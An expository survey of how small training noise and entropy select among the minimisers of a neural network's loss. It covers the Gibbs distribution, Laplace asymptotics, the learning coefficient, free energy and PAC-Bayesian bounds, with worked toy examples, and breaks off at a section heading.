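# How small noise and entropy select among the minima of a neural network's loss

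## The question and the basic terms

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and training searches for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. Large networks usually have far more weights than examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. Training ends at one of these settings, and which one depends partly on the starting point and partly on chance, because most training methods are random at every step. The effect of this randomness on which setting training reaches is called selection of minimisers by small noise. Even weak noise can make some perfect fits much more likely than others if it acts for long enough. In the cases that mathematicians understand best, the effect is the same as adding an entropy term to the quantity that training lowers.

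The phrase "selection of minimizers by small noise" comes from recent mathematical work on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, used it to describe a follow-up by Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025), *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, which adds an entropy term to the loss and solves for the minimisers of the sum.

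### Loss, training error and test error

The loss L is a single number that measures how badly a network fits its training examples. Menon (2024), in *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network*, gives the standard form. For n examples, each with an input Xₖ and a target output Yₖ, and for weights W,

L(W) = (1/n) Σₖ |f(Xₖ; W) − Yₖ|²,

which is the average squared gap between output and target. A minimiser is a setting of the weights at which the loss takes its lowest value. If the network can fit every example exactly, that lowest value is zero, and the minimisers together make up the zero-loss set.

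Training error is the average error on the examples used for training. Test error is the average error on new examples from the same source, which is what matters in use. The loss measures only training error, which can be very different from test error. Suppose a model with two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is trained on a single example with input (1, 1) and target 1. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit it. On the new input (1, 0), the output is w₁, which could be 1, ½ or −300, and the loss is the same in each case. Menon mentions the textbook example of a high-degree polynomial that passes through every data point and oscillates in between. Deep networks mostly avoid this, and he thinks a rigorous explanation has to come from the dynamics of training.

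### A curve of minimisers

The smallest network with a whole set of minimisers has two weights, u and v, in series: f(x) = uvx. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, use it as their opening picture. With one training example, input 1 and target 1, and a factor of one half for convenience, the loss is

L(u, v) = (uv − 1)²/2.

The loss is zero wherever uv = 1. In the plane of u and v, this is a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The points (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼) all lie on it and give the same function, f(x) = x. The *fibre* of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it. Here the fibre of f(x) = x is the entire zero-loss set.

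Every point on the hyperbola makes the same predictions, so where training stops along it doesn't affect test error. In the two-input model above, by contrast, every perfect fit was a different function. In real networks, many functions fit the data, and many weight settings produce each function. The hyperbola is a good guide to how weights move, but it doesn't by itself explain why networks predict well.

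Each training example imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation ordinarily removes one dimension from the zero-loss set, so n weights and d examples leave n − d dimensions. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this for networks with smooth activation functions (the nonlinear step that each unit applies), after at most an arbitrarily small change to the data and provided that the network can fit the data. The hyperbola has 2 − 1 = 1 dimension, but zero-loss sets in practice are much larger. A network with a million weights and fifty thousand examples, each with a single number as its target, would have a zero-loss set of 950,000 dimensions.

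The two branches of the hyperbola are separate only because the model is so small. Adding a second unit, so that f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x, connects them. If u₁ = v₁ = cos t and u₂ = v₂ = sin t, the loss is zero for every t, because cos²t + sin²t = 1. As t runs from 0 to π, the first pair of weights moves from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). Similarly, in deeper networks, one extra neuron per layer is enough to connect separate but equivalent minima into a single zero-loss manifold, according to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021).

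### The Hessian and flatness

Points in the zero-loss set differ in how the loss changes around them. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this change near each point. A small displacement δ from a minimiser with zero loss raises the loss to about ½ δᵀHδ. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The loss rises steeply in directions with large eigenvalues and, to second order, does not rise in directions with zero eigenvalues.

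*Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) gives the Hessian for the two-weight model. On the curve uv = 1, its rows are (v², 1) and (1, u²), and its eigenvalues are 0 along the curve and u² + v² across it. Similarly, Cooper's general result is that the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues at a typical point of the zero-loss set.

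A minimiser is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if it rises quickly. The flattest points on the hyperbola are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the curvature across the valley is 2. At (4, ¼) it is about 16. A step of length 0.1 straight across the valley therefore raises the loss by about 0.01 at (1, 1) and about 0.08 at (4, ¼).

For larger networks, people summarise the Hessian by either its largest eigenvalue or its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. The two are equal on the hyperbola but can differ in general. The settings (1, 1) and (4, ¼) compute the same function, but the second is about eight times sharper. Flatness in this sense is therefore a property of the weights and not of the function, and any explanation of good test error by flatness has to account for this.

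### Where gradient flow stops

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small steps downhill,

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L is the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and η is the step size, or learning rate. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

In the two-weight model the gradient is (uv − 1)(v, u), which is zero everywhere on the hyperbola uv = 1, so a trajectory that reaches the curve stops there. Along gradient flow, u² and v² both change at the rate −2uv(uv − 1), so u² − v² stays constant. From (2, 0) that difference is 4, and the only nearby point of the curve with the same difference is about (2.06, 0.49), where the curvature is 4.47. From (½, ½) the flow runs straight to (1, 1), the flattest point. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) contains the general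 version of this calculation, in which the conserved difference fixes the Hessian at the endpoint. Without noise, the initial weights therefore determine which minimum the flow reaches, and flatness plays no part.

Real steps have a finite size, which changes the result slightly. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, shows that each step of gradient descent multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²(uv − 1)². From (2, 0) with η = 0.1, the first step takes the difference from 4 to 3.96. The weights drift towards the flat point in this way only while there is error left to correct. If the steps are small enough for the weights to settle on the curve, uv − 1 goes to zero, the factor goes to 1, and the weights stop moving.

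### Noise, temperature and the Gibbs distribution

Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with equal random noise in every direction:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dB.

Here B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. Over a short time Δt, each weight moves downhill as before and also receives an independent, normally distributed kick with variance 2TΔt. The temperature T sets the strength of the noise. At T = 0 the equation is gradient flow.

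Suppose the weights are at (1, 1) and T = 0.01. The loss rises across the valley, so the gradient pulls the weights back when noise kicks them in that direction. The balance between kicks and pull leaves a random scatter with standard deviation √(T/2), about 0.07, which the weights reach within a time of order one half. There is no comparable pull along the valley. Ignoring the bend of the curve, the displacement in that direction grows roughly like √(2Tt), so the weights need a much longer time, about 50, to travel one unit. Noisy descent therefore keeps moving after gradient flow would have stopped.

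Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, show the same contrast in simulations of a different two-weight loss. Ordinary gradient descent reaches the zero-loss set and stops. A noisy version, which computes each gradient at randomly displaced weights, reaches the set about as fast and then moves slowly along it to where the valley is widest. Their noise is not Langevin noise, and much of the subject concerns how the result depends on the type of noise.

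If Langevin dynamics runs long enough, and if the loss rises steeply enough far from the origin, the weights forget their starting point. The probability of finding them at θ settles to the Gibbs distribution,

p(θ) = exp(−L(θ)/T) / Z,

where Z, the integral of exp(−L/T) over all weights, makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, each extra unit of loss costs a fixed factor in probability density, and the factor is more severe at low temperature. In the two-weight model the point (0, 0) has loss ½. Its density relative to a minimiser is e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 150, at T = 0.1, and e⁻⁵⁰ at T = 0.01. Cooling thus drains probability from everywhere except the neighbourhood of the zero-loss set.

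The formula gives every point in the zero-loss set the same density, since L is zero at all of them. Any preference among these points must come from the amount of low-loss space around them, and a wide valley has more of it than a narrow one.

The condition on the loss does not always hold. It fails for the loss whose minima form the hyperbola uv = 1, where Z is infinite and the weights escape along the curve unless a penalty on their size confines them. Equal noise in all directions is also an idealisation, because minibatch noise, which comes from computing each step on a few random examples, varies with the direction and with the weights.

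### Two meanings of entropy

This literature uses two definitions of entropy from physics, often without specifying which. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) compares them. The Gibbs entropy of a probability distribution p is −∫ p log p, leaving out a physical constant, and measures how widely the distribution spreads. The Boltzmann entropy of an individual state of a system is the logarithm of the volume of all the microscopic states that look the same as that one on a large scale.

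The noisy valley gives an example of the first. At T = 0.01 the scatter across the valley has a standard deviation of 0.071 at (1, 1) and 0.025 at (4, ¼). The entropy of a bell curve is the logarithm of its standard deviation plus a constant, so the scatter at the flat point, (1, 1), has higher entropy by log(0.071/0.025), or about 1.04.

For the second, take a network with two units, each of which uses the same weight on the way in and on the way out, so that f(x) = (u² + v²)x. The weights that compute f(x) = x form a circle of radius 1 and length 2π. Those that compute f(x) = 4x form a circle of radius 2, which is twice as long. The Boltzmann entropy of the function 4x is therefore higher by log 2, about 0.69. This number involves no temperature and no noise; it is a fact about how the architecture turns weights into functions. (The "volume" is a length here because the fibre is a curve.)

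Goldstein and colleagues concede that physics has no unique way to decide which states look the same. For a neural network, a natural choice is to treat two weight settings as the same when they compute the same function. Menon and Yu do this for deep linear networks, where the microscopic states are the individual weight settings and the observed state is the product of all the layers. They count only balanced weights, whose neighbouring layers match in magnitude, because the full fibre, the set of all weight settings with a given product, can have infinite volume, as the hyperbola does.

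The two entropies agree when a distribution is uniform over a set of equivalent states and zero elsewhere. In that case, −∫ p log p is the logarithm of the set's volume, as *Microscopic Reversibility and Macroscopic Behavior* notes. For example, a uniform distribution on the circle for 4x has entropy log 4π by either definition. For other distributions the two can differ, so an argument that switches from one to the other has a gap.

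### Three questions

The minimisers that noise favours in the long run depend on the kind of noise and on the training algorithm. The usual answer is flat minimisers, but in the exactly solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), minibatch noise can move the weights along the zero-loss set to sharper points even though much flatter ones exist. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) includes a toy problem whose minimisers form an ellipse, where two common training methods drift to different points under the same noise in the targets.

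The Gibbs distribution describes the limit of infinite time, and training may be too short to reach it. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), many earlier guarantees for Langevin dynamics hold only at low noise, where convergence is exponentially slow. Drifting along a connected valley is much faster than hopping between separate ones. Li, Wang and Arora analyse that drift over a number of steps proportional to 1/η² in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021).

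Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, report that training repeatedly escapes sharp valleys early on and then stays in one basin. This would make the early phase decisive in selecting a minimum. A stronger claim, the volume hypothesis, is that networks predict well mainly because good solutions fill more of weight space than poor ones. If so, noise would hardly be needed to find them.

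## Which minimisers survive as the noise goes to zero

We can compare the low-loss space around different minimisers by integrating the Gibbs factor exp(−L/T) over a neighbourhood of each. Laplace's method approximates these integrals accurately at low temperature, because almost all of each integral then comes from a small region where the loss is nearly quadratic.

### Isolated minima

Start with a single weight and a minimum where the loss is L_min and the curvature is h. At a small distance δ from the minimum the loss is about L_min + hδ²/2, so the integrand is a bell curve with standard deviation √(T/h), and

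∫ exp(−L/T) dδ ≈ exp(−L_min/T) √(2πT/h).

The exponential depends on the depth of the minimum, and the square root on the width of the scatter around it.

With d weights, the eigenvectors of the Hessian H give d perpendicular directions, and the integral splits into a product of d such square roots, one per eigenvalue. The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant det(H), so the probability mass near the minimum is proportional to

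exp(−L_min/T) (2πT)^(d/2) det(H)^(−1/2).

The middle factor is the same for every isolated minimum, so it cancels in any comparison. If several minima tie for the lowest loss, the exponential cancels too. The share of each then tends to its det(H)^(−1/2) divided by the sum of det(H)^(−1/2) over the tied minima. *A variational framework for modal estimation* (2026) gives this limit.

Suppose two wells are equally deep, and the curvature is 1 in every direction in one and 100 in every direction in the other. At temperature T = 0.01, the weights scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the flat well and 0.01 in the sharp one. With one weight, the flat well therefore holds ten times as much probability. With ten weights, the factor of ten applies in each direction, so the odds are 10¹⁰ to 1. Lowering T shrinks both standard deviations in the same proportion, so these odds stay the same as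 T goes to zero.

### Wells of unequal depth

Now raise the flat well by a small amount Δ. The odds in its favour become

10^d · exp(−Δ/T).

The two wells are equally probable when Δ/T = d log 10, or T ≈ Δ/(2.3d). Above that temperature the flat well holds more of the probability, and below it the deeper, sharper well does. With ten weights and Δ = 0.1, the crossover is at about T = 0.0043. At T = 0.01 the flat well is about 450,000 times as probable as the sharp one, and at T = 0.002 the sharp well is about 5 × 10¹¹ times as probable as the flat one.

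As T goes to zero, the deeper well always ends up with all the probability, because the advantage of width is fixed while the advantage of depth grows without bound. This holds without the quadratic approximation. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (2021) proves that if exp(−L) has a finite integral, then for any ε > 0 the probability of a loss more than ε above the lowest value goes to zero. With the loss measured from its lowest value, the weights with loss above ε contribute at most a constant times exp(−ε/T) to the integral of exp(−L/T). Those with loss below ε/2 fill some positive volume and contribute at least that volume times exp(−ε/(2T)), which is far larger when T is small.

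The crossover temperature, below which the lowest minimum dominates, falls in proportion to 1/d. For a million weights with the same curvatures and the same Δ = 0.1, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. In a large model, a somewhat worse but much flatter region can therefore dominate at any temperature of practical interest. Noise prefers flat minima only above the crossover temperature or when minima have exactly the same loss. Such ties are common in networks with more weights than examples, since every perfect fit has loss zero.

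### Curves and surfaces of minimisers

The minimisers of such networks usually form connected sets, and on these the formula for isolated minima breaks down. The Hessian has zero eigenvalues along the set, so its determinant is zero. The remedy is to use Laplace's method only in the directions across the set and to add up the results along it. For a smooth set M of dimension k, the mass is about

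(2πT)^((d−k)/2) ∫_M det(H⊥)^(−1/2),

where H⊥ is the Hessian restricted to the d − k directions across the set.

The power of T now depends on the dimension of the set, because only directions with positive curvature contribute a factor of √T. If the minimisers form separate pieces of different dimension, the pieces of highest dimension hold all the mass in the limit as T goes to zero. Hwang proved this in *Laplace's Method Revisited* (1980) for smooth compact pieces (compact means bounded and containing all edge points).

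An example with two weights shows that the dimension of a set of minimisers can matter more than its flatness when the noise is small. The minimisers are an isolated point with curvature 1 in both directions and, far away from it, a circle of radius 1 with curvature 100 across it. The point has mass 2πT and the circle has mass 2π√(2πT/100). The ratio of the circle's mass to the point's is about 0.25/√T, which is 2.5 at T = 0.01, 25 at T = 10⁻⁴ and 250 at T = 10⁻⁶. The circle's probability therefore tends to 1 as T goes to zero, even though every point on it is sharper than the isolated point by both the largest eigenvalue and the trace.

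On the surviving pieces, the limiting density is proportional to det(H⊥)^(−1/2). Hasenpflug, Rudolf and Sprungk (2022) state the theorem in this form, with its conditions, in *Wasserstein convergence rates of increasingly concentrating probability measures*. On the hyperbola uv = 1 of the two-weight model, the curvature across the curve is u² + v², so the density at (1, 1) is about 2.8 times the density at (4, ¼), the same as the ratio of the scatter widths at the two points.

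The limit therefore spreads over the whole set. The flattest point has the highest density, but the other points keep a positive density however far T falls. Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025) note this for a single connected set in *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*. With many weights, though, the density can vary enormously. If the curvature is 10% higher in each of 1,000 directions, the density falls by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰. A large region of moderate density can also hold more probability than a small region of high density.

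A squared loss can be written as |F(θ)|², where F lists the suitably scaled errors on all the training examples. Then det(H⊥)^(1/2) is, up to a constant, the generalised Jacobian of F, which measures how strongly the errors respond to small changes in the weights. De Bortoli and Desolneux (2021), in *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures*, use this to write the limiting density as one over the Jacobian. Among the weights that fit the data, the density is therefore highest where small changes in the weights change the outputs least. They also show that multiplying the Gibbs density by the Jacobian cancels this preference and leaves a uniform distribution over the minimisers.

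Masiha and colleagues prove that, as the temperature T goes to zero, the gap between the Gibbs distribution and its limit shrinks at least as fast as √T. They measure the gap by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Hasenpflug and colleagues point out that the rate can't be better in general, because a bell curve around a single minimiser already has a width proportional to √T.

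### Where the minimisers cross

Hwang's theorem requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction across the set of minimisers. A simple loss that breaks this condition is L = x²y², with both weights between −1 and 1. It is zero on both axes, and its whole Hessian is zero where they cross. At the point (a, 0), the loss rises in the y direction like a²y², with curvature 2a². The formula above would therefore make the density along the axis proportional to 1/|a|, which grows without bound towards the crossing and has an infinite integral.

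At any positive temperature the mass is finite, because the valley cannot be wider than the square. The quadratic approximation fails once the valley is as wide as the square, which happens when |a| is about √T. The integral of 1/a from √T to 1 is ½ log(1/T), so the total mass is of order √T · log(1/T). A stretch of axis away from the crossing has mass of order √T, so its share of the total is of order 1/log(1/T), which goes to zero with T. In the limit, all the probability is at the crossing, where both weights are zero.

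The approach to this limit is very slow. The small square where |x| and |y| are both below 0.1 covers 1% of the area. It holds about 42% of the probability at T = 10⁻⁶ and 69% at T = 10⁻¹², and reaches 90% only at T = 10⁻⁴⁰. At moderate temperatures, the weights are noticeably more likely to be near a crossing like this one, but they are not confined there.

An isolated minimum can also keep a share of the limiting probability alongside a curve of minima. Near a minimum where L = x⁴ + y⁴, the scatter has a width proportional to T^(1/4) in each direction, so the point has a mass proportional to √T, the same power as a curve in the plane. Ievlev (2026), in *Laplace Asymptotics near Stratified Minimum Sets*, finds a similar balance for a planar robot arm with three joints. The joint angles that put the hand exactly on its target form a smooth curve, plus one isolated setting where a joint is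 at its limit. As the measurement noise goes to zero, the two have masses of the same order, so the limiting distribution puts some probability along the curve and some at the isolated setting.

### The learning coefficient

Dimension is therefore the wrong thing to compare when the loss is degenerate, meaning that it is flatter than quadratic in some direction across the set. The quantity that works in all these cases is volume. The factor exp(−L/T) is close to 1 where the loss is far below T and close to 0 where it is far above, so the mass of a region is roughly the volume of its weights with loss below T. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. For small ε it follows the law

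V(ε) ≈ C ε^κ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent κ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls κ the real log canonical threshold and writes it λ. When κ is smaller, the volume shrinks more slowly as ε falls, leaving more volume at low loss. The Gibbs mass follows the same law with T in place of ε, apart from a constant factor that Ievlev gives as Γ(κ + 1), where Γ is the gamma function.

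For an isolated minimum, the weights with loss below ε fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) det(H)^(−1/2), so κ = d/2 and m = 1, and the determinant goes into the constant C. For x²y², the area with loss below ε in one quarter of the square is √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so κ = ½ and m = 2.

| Loss near the minimiser | κ | m |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated minimum, curved in all d directions | d/2 | 1 |
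| Smooth set of dimension k, curved in all directions across it | (d − k)/2 | 1 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 1/2 | 1 |
| x²y², at the crossing | 1/2 | 2 |
| (x² + y²)²x², at the origin | 1/3 | 1 |

As the noise goes to zero, all the mass concentrates in the region with the smallest κ. If two regions have the same κ, it concentrates in the one with the larger m, but only by a factor of log(1/T), which is why convergence is so slow for x²y². If κ and m are both equal, the constants C determine how the mass is divided, as they did for the wells with curvatures 1 and 100.

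Finding κ for a complicated loss takes a change of coordinates. Watanabe relies on a theorem of Hironaka, by which any analytic loss (one that equals its own power series near each point) has coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which it is a product of even powers,

L − L_min = u₁^(2k₁) ··· u_d^(2k_d).

The volume element in these coordinates contains factors |u_j|^(h_j). Each coordinate has the ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). κ is the smallest of these ratios, and m is the number of coordinates that share it.

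In polar coordinates, with x = r cos φ, the last loss in the table is r⁶cos²φ and the area element is r dr dφ. The recipe gives (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3 for the radius, and it gives ½ for the angle because cos φ crosses zero linearly. The minimisers form the line x = 0, where κ = ½ except at the origin, where κ = 1/3. The rest of the line's share of the probability falls like T^(1/6), much faster than the share of the arms in x²y². *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* uses this loss as a test case and likewise describes the low-temperature distribution first spreading along the line and then gathering at the origin.

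In a neural network, κ is half the number of training examples wherever the zero-loss set is smooth and each example removes one dimension from it. A network with a million weights, trained on fifty thousand examples with one target each, has κ = 25,000 at such points, compared with 500,000 for an isolated minimum with the same number of weights. Singular points in the zero-loss set can only lower κ. How much they lower it in trained networks has to be measured.

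### Sample size as inverse temperature

The learning coefficient comes from Bayesian statistics, where the same integral appears. If L is the average negative log-likelihood over n examples, the posterior distribution over the weights is proportional to the prior times exp(−nL). This is a Gibbs distribution with temperature 1/n, so collecting more data lowers the temperature.

The total mass of prior times likelihood is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the data. Its negative logarithm is the Bayesian free energy F. Put T = 1/n into the volume law and take the logarithm:

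F ≈ nL_min + κ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

This is Watanabe's formula, and *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) gives the remainder, a random term that stays bounded as n grows. For a model with a single isolated minimum, κ is d/2, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, in which each parameter adds a penalty of ½ log n. In a singular model the total penalty is smaller, and the number of parameters does not determine it.

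The formula has the same trade-off between depth and volume as the two-well example. Suppose one region of weight space has κ = 10 and a loss of 0.01, and another has κ = 100 and a loss of zero. With 1,000 examples their free energies are about 79 and 691, so the posterior sits almost entirely in the region that fits worse. With a million examples they are about 10,138 and 1,382, and the posterior favours the region that fits better. The switch comes at roughly 104,000 examples. The flat well's advantage was constant, whereas the more degenerate region's advantage here grows like log n, but the difference in the loss term grows like n and eventually outweighs it.

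The formula requires a value for κ, which is hard to derive for a realistic model. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) proves that a single average over a heated posterior, in which the log-likelihood is multiplied by 1/log n, has the same expansion as the free energy, so the free energy can be estimated without knowing κ. The paper also shows how to estimate κ from samples when the true source of the data is unknown.

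Collecting more data differs from lowering T because each new example changes the loss. The κ in Watanabe's formula belongs to the loss averaged over the whole data source. The Gibbs distribution of a network trained on a fixed set of examples depends instead on the κ of its training loss, which can differ. Much of Watanabe's work is about controlling the random gap between the two losses near singular points, where a naive expansion gives 0/0.

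### What the limit assumes

All of these results assume that the total mass is finite. For the hyperbola uv = 1, it is infinite unless a penalty confines the weights. Hasenpflug and colleagues also need a tail condition, which rules out an infinite sequence of wells, far from the minimisers, whose lowest points approach the minimum loss.

The other assumption is that the weights reach equilibrium. The formulas contain the depth and width of each well but no barrier heights, as if the weights could always get from one well to another. This assumption is mild when the minimisers form a single connected, bounded set and there are no other local minima. For this case, Masiha and colleagues prove a bound which implies that the time Langevin dynamics needs to settle grows no faster than 1/T as T falls, which is how the time to diffuse along the set scales. With separate wells the assumption can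 fail badly. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* includes a test with one weight and the loss (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, where κ is 1/6 at w₀ and 1/4 at −w₀. The Bayesian posterior concentrates at w₀ as the data accumulate, but runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that started near −w₀ stayed there throughout the experiment.

SGD may also settle into a different equilibrium. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that its local steady state, if it has one, is close to a Bayesian posterior at a modified temperature. Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar (2026), in *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon*, apply Hwang's theorem to SGD with a small fixed step and again get the weights det(H)^(−1/2). But their H is the Hessian of a function V that depends on the noise as well as the loss, and the lowest points of V need not minimise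 the loss.

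## Why entropy acts as a regulariser

In the example of the two wells, a flat well could hold more probability than a deeper, sharper one, and the temperature set the rate of exchange between width and depth. The free energy expresses this exchange as a single objective. For a probability distribution p over the weights, it is the expected loss minus T times the Gibbs entropy:

F(p) = ∫ L p + T ∫ p log p.

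A regulariser is a term added to the loss that makes the total lower for some solutions than for others. The entropy term lowers the total for distributions that are more spread out.

### The Gibbs distribution minimises the free energy

Write p* for the Gibbs distribution exp(−L/T)/Z. Then L = −T log p* − T log Z, and substituting this into the free energy gives

F(p) = T ∫ p log(p/p*) − T log Z.

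The remaining integral is the relative entropy of p with respect to p*, written KL(p‖p*). It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The Gibbs distribution is therefore the unique minimiser of the free energy, and the minimum value is −T log Z.

Langevin dynamics also moves towards this minimum in a definite sense. As the weights move at random, their distribution changes smoothly according to the Fokker–Planck equation, and its free energy falls at the rate

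dF/dt = −∫ p |∇L + T∇log p|².

The right-hand side is zero only if log p equals −L/T plus a constant, which is the Gibbs distribution again. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, proved the stronger result that the distribution follows the direction of steepest descent of F. They divide time into short steps of length s and at each step choose the p that minimises ½d(p_old, p)² + sF(p), where p_old is the distribution from the previous step and d is the Wasserstein distance in its root-mean-square form. As s goes to zero, this scheme converges to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation.

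If the loss is constant, only the entropy term remains, and the theorem gives a precise form to the old idea that diffusion maximises entropy. Z is then infinite, so there is no Gibbs distribution. The free energy still falls, but it has no minimum.

### The cost of curvature

Take one weight in a well where the loss is hδ²/2, and let p be a Gaussian centred on the minimum with variance s. The expected loss is hs/2 and the entropy is ½ log(2πes), so

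F = hs/2 − (T/2) log(2πes).

Narrowing the Gaussian lowers the expected loss but also lowers the entropy. The best compromise is s = T/h, where

F = (T/2) log h − (T/2) log(2πT).

At this variance the expected loss is T/2 for every curvature h, so sharp and flat wells of equal depth differ in free energy only through the entropy, which adds (T/2) log h. The free energy of a well with curvature 100 is therefore 2.3T higher than that of a well with curvature 1. With ten weights, each with these curvatures, the difference is 23T. This reaches 0.1 at T = 0.0043, which is why the flat well raised by 0.1 lost its advantage at that temperature. In general the entropy adds (T/2) log det(H), which is equivalent to the determinant weights of the previous section.

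In *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) argued from entropy that a wide, shallow minimum can be a better choice than a deep one. They wrote the Bayesian posterior as a sum over minima, each with a free energy equal to its average error, plus a penalty on the size of the weights, minus its entropy. The entropy is the average log eigenvalue multiplied by −1/2. The penalty and the entropy are both multiplied by the number of weights per example, which acts as a temperature. The formula assumes that no eigenvalue is zero, which is false for networks with more weights than examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and keep only the large positive eigenvalues in such cases.

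### From weights to functions

The loss depends on the weights only through the function they compute. Suppose that each weight can take finitely many values, as it does in a computer, and that a function f has N(f) implementations. Every implementation has a probability proportional to exp(−L(f)/T), so the function has probability proportional to

N(f) exp(−L(f)/T) = exp(−[L(f) − T log N(f)]/T).

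The most probable function minimises L(f) − T log N(f), the loss minus T times the Boltzmann entropy, where N(f) is the number of implementations of f. A function with 10⁶ implementations has an advantage of T log 10⁴, or about 9.2T, over a function with 100. At T = 0.01, it is more probable unless its loss is more than 0.092 higher.

With continuous weights, volume replaces the count. The relevant volume is that of all weights whose function lies within a small tolerance of f, so it depends on the thickness of this layer around the fibre as well as the fibre's extent. In the network f(x) = (u² + v²)x, the weights that give a slope between a and a + 0.01 form a ring of area 0.01π for every a, because the disc u² + v² ≤ a has area πa. The circle of weights for 4x is twice as long as the circle for x, but the ring around it is half as thick. Langevin noise therefore does not favour 4x over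 x, even though 4x would have the higher Boltzmann entropy if only length counted.

### Priors and bounds on test error

Entropy measures spread relative to ordinary volume. A Bayesian measures it relative to a prior distribution π over the weights, which changes the free energy to

F(p) = ∫ L p + T KL(p‖π).

The minimiser is then proportional to π exp(−L/T). If the loss is the average negative log-likelihood and T = 1/n, this is the Bayesian posterior again. A Gaussian prior of variance σ² has the same effect as adding T|θ|²/(2σ²) to the loss, which is the usual weight decay penalty.

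The same relative entropy appears in bounds on test error. PAC-Bayesian theorems apply to a learner that draws its weights at random from a distribution p that depends on the data. They bound the gap between its test error and training error by an expression that grows with KL(p‖π)/n, where π is a prior fixed in advance. The Gibbs distribution minimises several versions of the bound, so the entropy term also acts as a penalty for fitting the data closely in this theory.

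Earlier bounds of this kind for the Gibbs distribution were of order β/n or its square root, where β = 1/T. They hold equally for data with random labels, so they become useless once β exceeds n and the network can fit anything. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, remove this limitation with an identity from statistical mechanics. The derivative of −log Z with respect to β is the mean training loss at inverse temperature β. So −log Z is the area A under the curve of mean training loss, from inverse temperature 0 up to β. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and a draw from the Gibbs distribution has zero training loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ its test loss is at most

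2(A + log(2√n/δ))/n.

The area A can't exceed −log V, where V is the prior probability of the weights with zero loss. With 8,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a solution set that holds only e⁻⁴⁰⁰ of the prior guarantees a test loss of at most about 0.10. If the labels are random, V is much smaller. The 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways of assigning 8,000 examples to two classes share a total prior probability of one, so a typical labelling gets at most about e⁻⁵⁵⁴⁵. As β grows, A approaches −log V and the bound rises above 1, so it guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels.

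Maurer and colleagues tested the idea with noisy SGD on 8,000 images. They used MNIST (handwritten digits, split into 0–4 and 5–9) and CIFAR-10 (photographs, split into animals and vehicles). The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 and 1,500 units, and β ranged up to 64,000. With random labels, the training error fell to about 0.1 or less, while the bound stayed above 0.5, the true error rate on such data. With true labels, the bound stayed just above the test error. The two cases already differed at high temperature (small β). On MNIST with true labels, the training error had dropped from 0.5 to 0.17 by β = 500.

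These numbers are predictions, not guarantees, because a rigorous version would need impractically small step sizes of about 10⁻⁷. Maurer and colleagues instead multiply the area for random labels by the factor that brings its bound up to 0.5 (0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10), then apply the same factor to the true labels. They describe the resulting tightness as a purely experimental finding. The bound is looser on the full ten-class MNIST task, where a convolutional network had a test error of 1.8% and a bound of 20%. The best comparable certificate from earlier work, by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, was 22%.

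### Wide networks as distributions over neurons

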